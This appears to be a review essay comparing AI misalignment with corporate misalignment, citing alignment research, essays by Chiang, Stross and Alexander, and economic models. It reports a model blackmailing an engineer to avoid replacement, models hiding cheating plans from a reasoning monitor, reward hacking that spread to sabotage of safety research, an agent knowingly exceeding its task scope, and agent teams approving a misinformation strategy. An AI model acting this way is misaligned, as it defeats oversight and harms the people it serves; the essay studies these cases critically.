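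Christiano's warning about tests that reward seeming honest also gained support. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it planning to cheat. When they penalised such plans during training, the model learned to leave them out of its reasoning and often cheated anyway. Before they added the penalty, though, the written reasoning had given them the kind of advantage that Christiano says suppression requires.

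The evidence on influence-seeking is more mixed. *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* cites laboratory tests in which models blackmail developers to avoid being replaced. In one test, from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model read fictional emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. But Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. The result shows that a model can act to preserve itself, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training favoured models that seek influence.

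*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to testing that. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in some longer tasks. This supports Christiano's suggestion that there is no clear line between exploiting a proxy and abandoning it. But telling the model during training that cheating on those tasks was acceptable removed most of the wider bad behaviour. The model still cheated, but learning to cheat no longer seemed to make it behave badly in general.

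## Whether AI misalignment is therefore a familiar risk

Christiano explained his worry about influence-seeking AI by comparing it to growth-obsessed companies. Other writers have used the same comparison to argue that fear of AI is misplaced or comes too late.

### Corporations as slow AI

In 2017 Elon Musk described a strawberry-picking AI that covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields so that it can pick more. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says he found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that companies already behave this way. The people in charge can ask the question, but capitalism doesn't reward them for asking. Uber, for instance, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted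 the payments from their earnings.

Chiang concludes that technology executives imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. He thinks their fear is probably sincere, but he doesn't take it as a sign of a real threat. He worries more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and finds it ironic that people want to align AI with human goals when they did nothing to align Facebook with the public good.

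The novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison the same month in *Dude you broke the Future* (2017), a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, where he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He thinks Tesla and SpaceX share an unstated goal, revenue, even though one sells cars and the other rocket launches, because a company without revenue goes bust or gets bought by a rival. Unlike Chiang, who uses the history of corporations to explain why people fear AI, Stross treats it as a guide to how AI will behave.

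One of Stross's own figures weakens the comparison. He says that the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500 share index has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today, largely because companies take one another over. If so, even very large companies are much easier to get rid of than the machine Musk has in mind.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts the likeness between companies and AI but draws the opposite conclusion to Chiang's. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism whatever makes money, and politics whatever wins votes. People are unusual in caring about many things, so a company and a future AI may resemble each other because neither is human. The people at Facebook know that users enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.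 A superintelligent AI might also know what people value and not care. Alexander compares Chiang's reasoning to saying that nobody will build a fusion power station because the stars already work like one.

He also distrusts explanations that rely on projection, in which people see their own faults in something else. He has seen listeners decide that a woman who says her husband hates their children must unconsciously hate them herself, and then discover that the husband was abusing them. In any case, Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Bostrom set out the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest, so it didn't come from technology billionaires.

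Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. That is partly fair, but Chiang also says that nobody needs to worry about Google's AI research division. Other readers complained that Alexander gives hardly any reason to expect a dangerous AI. They are right about this post, in which he shows that Chiang's argument fails but not that the danger is real.

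But Chiang's comparison does help answer his own question of why a clever machine wouldn't reconsider its goal. A large company employs thousands of clever people and may still not reconsider its goal, so cleverness alone evidently isn't enough.

### Whether the warning comes too late

Heystee thinks the pursuit of efficiency is already out of control, so the warnings from Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety come too late. In Heystee's view, they are also wrong to expect the danger to come from a particular machine and to assume that people can still redirect technology. Heystee nevertheless avoids calling present technology "rogue", because a rogue AI would openly frustrate people's wishes, whereas a technological society shapes those wishes to suit it, so most people contribute willingly.

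None of this makes AI less dangerous, and Heystee defers to the experts on how likely a rogue superintelligence is. But the distinction creates a problem for the familiarity thesis, because if present technology isn't rogue and a future AI might be, people have had little practice with the kind of danger that worries Bostrom. The remedies also differ, since a government could at least order a data centre to shut down, but no one can switch off a whole society's preference for efficiency.

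### Whether a language model is an agent at all

Some people who work on AI joke that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is a shoggoth. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in a novel by H. P. Lovecraft that rebelled against their makers. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) respond that the monster is a familiar one, similar to markets and bureaucracies, which are much older.

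Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (2023), a blog post about the essay, explains the reasoning. A language model reduces a huge amount of human writing to a form that people can use, so it is more like a library catalogue than a mind. Markets, companies and states also simplify and reuse what people think, but unlike a language model, they operate through people. Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank notion" he has long held.

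The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what a summary leaves out and who gains from the omission. Suppose a minister has a language model summarise thousands of reports from the provinces. She may learn more than she would from one statistic, but officials there will soon learn to write reports that the model summarises favourably, much as Soviet factory directors tailored their reports to planners' targets.

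Farrell and Shalizi go further and deny that such models are agents in the making. In 2026, however, AI agents exceeded their authority in several real incidents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that judged an attack outside its intended scope but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". The agent looked for another way when the permitted ones failed, which is the mark of an adaptive goal and something a library catalogue never does. But people had given it the task, so this doesn't show that it wanted anything for its own sake.

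Farrell and Shalizi's description seems right for a model that answers a question and stops, but wrong for the same model once someone has given it tools and told it to keep working until it finishes.

### What people survived

People have lived with misaligned companies for centuries. That history is reassuring about misaligned AI only if whatever restrained the companies would also restrain AI.

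The East India Company escaped many of the usual restraints. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where it had its own army and was not accountable to the inhabitants. When the rains failed a few years later, it kept collecting, and the famine of 1769–70 killed at least a million people, or ten million by some estimates. Parliament eventually brought the company under control because the company depended on it for loans and for its charter, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories. Britain easily survived the company despite the enormous loss of life in Bengal, but the remedy depended on a body more powerful than the company.

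The table compares a large company with an advanced AI system that pursues the wrong goal.

| | Large company | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often takes months over a big decision, which gives auditors and courts time | Could make thousands of decisions between two board meetings |
| Copying | Has to hire and train new people for each new branch | Developers can run another copy wherever they have the hardware |
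| Unity of purpose | Employees have aims of their own, and some leak documents | Copies may share the same aims |
| Human staff | Stops if enough people refuse to work | Needs people to supply power, chips and repairs, but perhaps fewer over time |
| Openness to law | Has directors, assets and a registered address | Has an owner whom a court can reach, unless someone steals it or it escapes |
| Limits of ability | Can do far more than one person, but relies on ideas that people can have and recognise | Has no known limit at the human level |

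Copying can make an AI system either safer or more dangerous than a human staff. Suppose a company has a hundred branch managers, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to falsify the accounts. On average one of them will cheat, and about 99 honest colleagues may notice. If the company replaces them with a hundred copies of an AI system that has a 1% chance of having learned to cheat, the expected number of cheats is still one. But there is a 99% chance that none of the copies will cheat and a 1% chance that they all will, with no honest copy left to report it.

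Disagreement among the people inside institutions has often protected the public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators thousands of internal documents about the harm the company's products did. Companies can't easily prevent such leaks, because employees need a good deal of inside information to do their jobs. An AI system that shared its owner's secrets with other copies of itself would run less risk of a leak.

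Pooling people's abilities has limits. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with strong young players advising them. They played much better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Companies do better at work they can divide up, such as designing an airliner, which no single person could do. But when a problem needs one very good idea, a company has to wait for someone to have it and for someone else to recognise it. An AI more capable than any employee would not face that limit, and regulators trying to outwit it would not have the advantage they sometimes have over a company.

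Reliance on human staff is perhaps the most important difference, since implicit alignment depends on it. Stross notes that this reliance is disappearing from companies too. He says corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but now keep each one only until software can do the job more efficiently.

AI is in some ways easier to control than a company. Researchers can put a system through the same simulated emergency a thousand times, which nobody can do with a company, and they can delete it without laying off a workforce. But they may not be allowed to delete it. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, the journalist Garrison Lovely observes that companies are already good at continuing risky activities that the public wants stopped. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing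 in existence, and that it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

Lovely's point makes the comparison less reassuring. People would face misaligned AI together with misaligned companies because, at least at first, the AI will belong to companies, which have lawyers and lobbyists to defend it.

### Organisations made of AI agents

AI agents working together in an organisation might correct one another's mistakes or repeat the failures of human offices. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents that ran on the same model but had different jobs. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

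In ten of the twelve tasks, the team acted as a consultancy. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based the clients' problems on cases in which American federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. Regulators said a real lender had achieved these goals through discrimination.

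The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more. The other had to select which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from the ones Anthropic publishes for Claude, and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents also refused more tasks, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, a gap of 2.27 points remained. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the single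 agents higher, giving their proposals an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals.

The records of the agents' work suggest why. A manager divided up the job, and agents assigned to project revenue or search the web seldom considered whom the plan might hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise objections by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them. On the news task, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent did so, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

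This is the best evidence here that an organisational failure can recur without any people in the organisation. Dividing up work can hide the overall result from everyone doing it, whether they are clerks or programs. The evidence also qualifies the worry that copies of one model will always act as a bloc, since some of these agents did dissent. Their dissent achieved little because, unlike Haugen, they had nobody outside the team to tell.

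With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (now on a scale from 0 to 1) between the team and the single agent shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task both improved, but the gap stayed at 0.14. AI organisations therefore have a remedy that human companies lack, since no company can replace its entire staff overnight with people who have better judgment. But the newer model did not narrow the gap on one of the three kinds of task, and testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed which.

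Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so their experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. The human raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law. Models from OpenAI showed no general gap, although one scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and another had trouble sending emails in the right format. Großmann concludes more broadly that aligning each system doesn't guarantee an aligned group, and that even an aligned group can do harm once it deals with other people and institutions. The experiment supports the first claim for some models but doesn't test the second.

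### Which remedies carry over

Employers have always had to give instructions that don't cover everything. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem with the design of AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). If an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way, the worker walks round it without being told to, because he knows what people generally expect. If he and his employer disagree, custom or a court can fill the gap in the contract. A robot that earns points only for delivering boxes loses none by knocking over the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI systems to draw on the same shared norms that make human contracts work.

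Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms, including that people object to broken vases. But the agent that Großmann quotes carried on even though it had identified that it was exceeding its task. The worker avoids breaking the vase partly because he could lose his job, and designers still have to find a comparable deterrent for machines.

The law of agency, which Kolt applies to AI, governs people who act for others. An agent has to stay within his authority, keep his client informed and put her interests before his own. If an estate agent secretly sells a client's house to his own brother at a low price, the client can sue him, and he may lose his licence. An agent's legal duties describe quite well what people want from an AI agent, but the penalties don't work on an AI agent because it has no money or licence to lose. The law therefore has to hold the company behind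 it responsible.

Liability works for moderate harms. But suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A purely self-interested owner would refuse to spend $20 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Compulsory insurance would help if any insurer could pay out $100 billion. The same problem arises with chemical plants and nuclear power stations, so in this respect the risk is familiar and known to be difficult to deal with.

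Some economists hope that self-interest would restrain even an AI that nobody could punish. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it.

Thompson then considers what happens as people lose their advantages. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will steal less so that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI will leave them enough to keep producing, like a dictator who expects to tax them again next year. And if the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can produce only what they need to live on until it pays them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people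 can't punish or escape.

A numerical example shows how the argument about patience works and where it fails. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if the AI takes no more than 40, and produce nothing ever again if it takes everything. Taking 40 a year is better for the AI than taking 100 once, provided it values a unit next year at more than 0.6 of a unit now. But if it could take everything and then use machines on people's land to produce 60 units a year, starting next year, taking everything would be better for it, however patient it is. Competition between rivals and payment in advance have the same weakness, because both protect people only while they supply something useful to the AI that it can't get more easily without them. Thompson's remedies are a form of implicit alignment, and they would fail under the conditions that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

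Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers AI agents that work inside ordinary firms. Each agent controls a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. It can divert some of this, *b*, from useful work to raising a score that its owner doesn't care about, such as a result on a test that it has learned to game. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m* × profit from the remaining capacity (*A* − *b*) + score from *b*

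where *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score.

Diversion then changes the agents' incentives in two opposing ways. When agents divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes the disaster more likely, and because the disaster would destroy income without affecting the score, useful work becomes less attractive.

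For example, suppose that diverting *b* units gives a score of log(1 + *b*), which rises at a rate of 1/(1 + *b*), and that a unit of useful work adds 0.25 to profit. The agent diverts 3 units, where the two are equal. If lower wages raise the value of useful work to 0.33, it diverts only 2. If there is instead a 40% chance of losing half of all income, *m* falls to 0.8, useful work is worth 0.2, and the agent diverts 4. Pinter shows that an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion, because agents that expect a disaster divert more and so make it more likely.

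In his basic model, private investors can build too much AI capacity, because none of them counts the risk they impose on everyone else. A small coordinated cut would then make people better off. But in an example with two industries, investors build too little capacity in one of them, so a general tax on AI could make things worse. Spending more on checking the agents doesn't always help by itself, but moving some money from new capacity to checking can.

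All of this assumes that the agent cares about its firm's profit as well as its score. Without the profit term, it diverts everything, whatever happens to wages. The market therefore disciplines only an agent that is already partly aligned, much as a bonus influences only a manager who wants money. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for his equations, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. He calls this exercise exploratory, and it would be odd to rely on it, since it uses AI systems' own answers to judge how far people can trust them.

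Remedies for companies mostly assume that somebody can say what the owner wants and that satisfying the owner is good enough. Chiang and Stross are most useful where they deny the second assumption. An AI that did exactly what Purdue Pharma wanted would have sold more OxyContin. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) starts from this difficulty and argues that people need to align AI systems and the institutions that use them at the same time. That is a much larger task than training a well-behaved model, and it is slower because some of those institutions are companies that profit from staying as they are. But a government can begin with its existing powers over companies. It could, for instance, require any firm that runs teams of AI agents to give the agents a way to report objections to someone outside the team.
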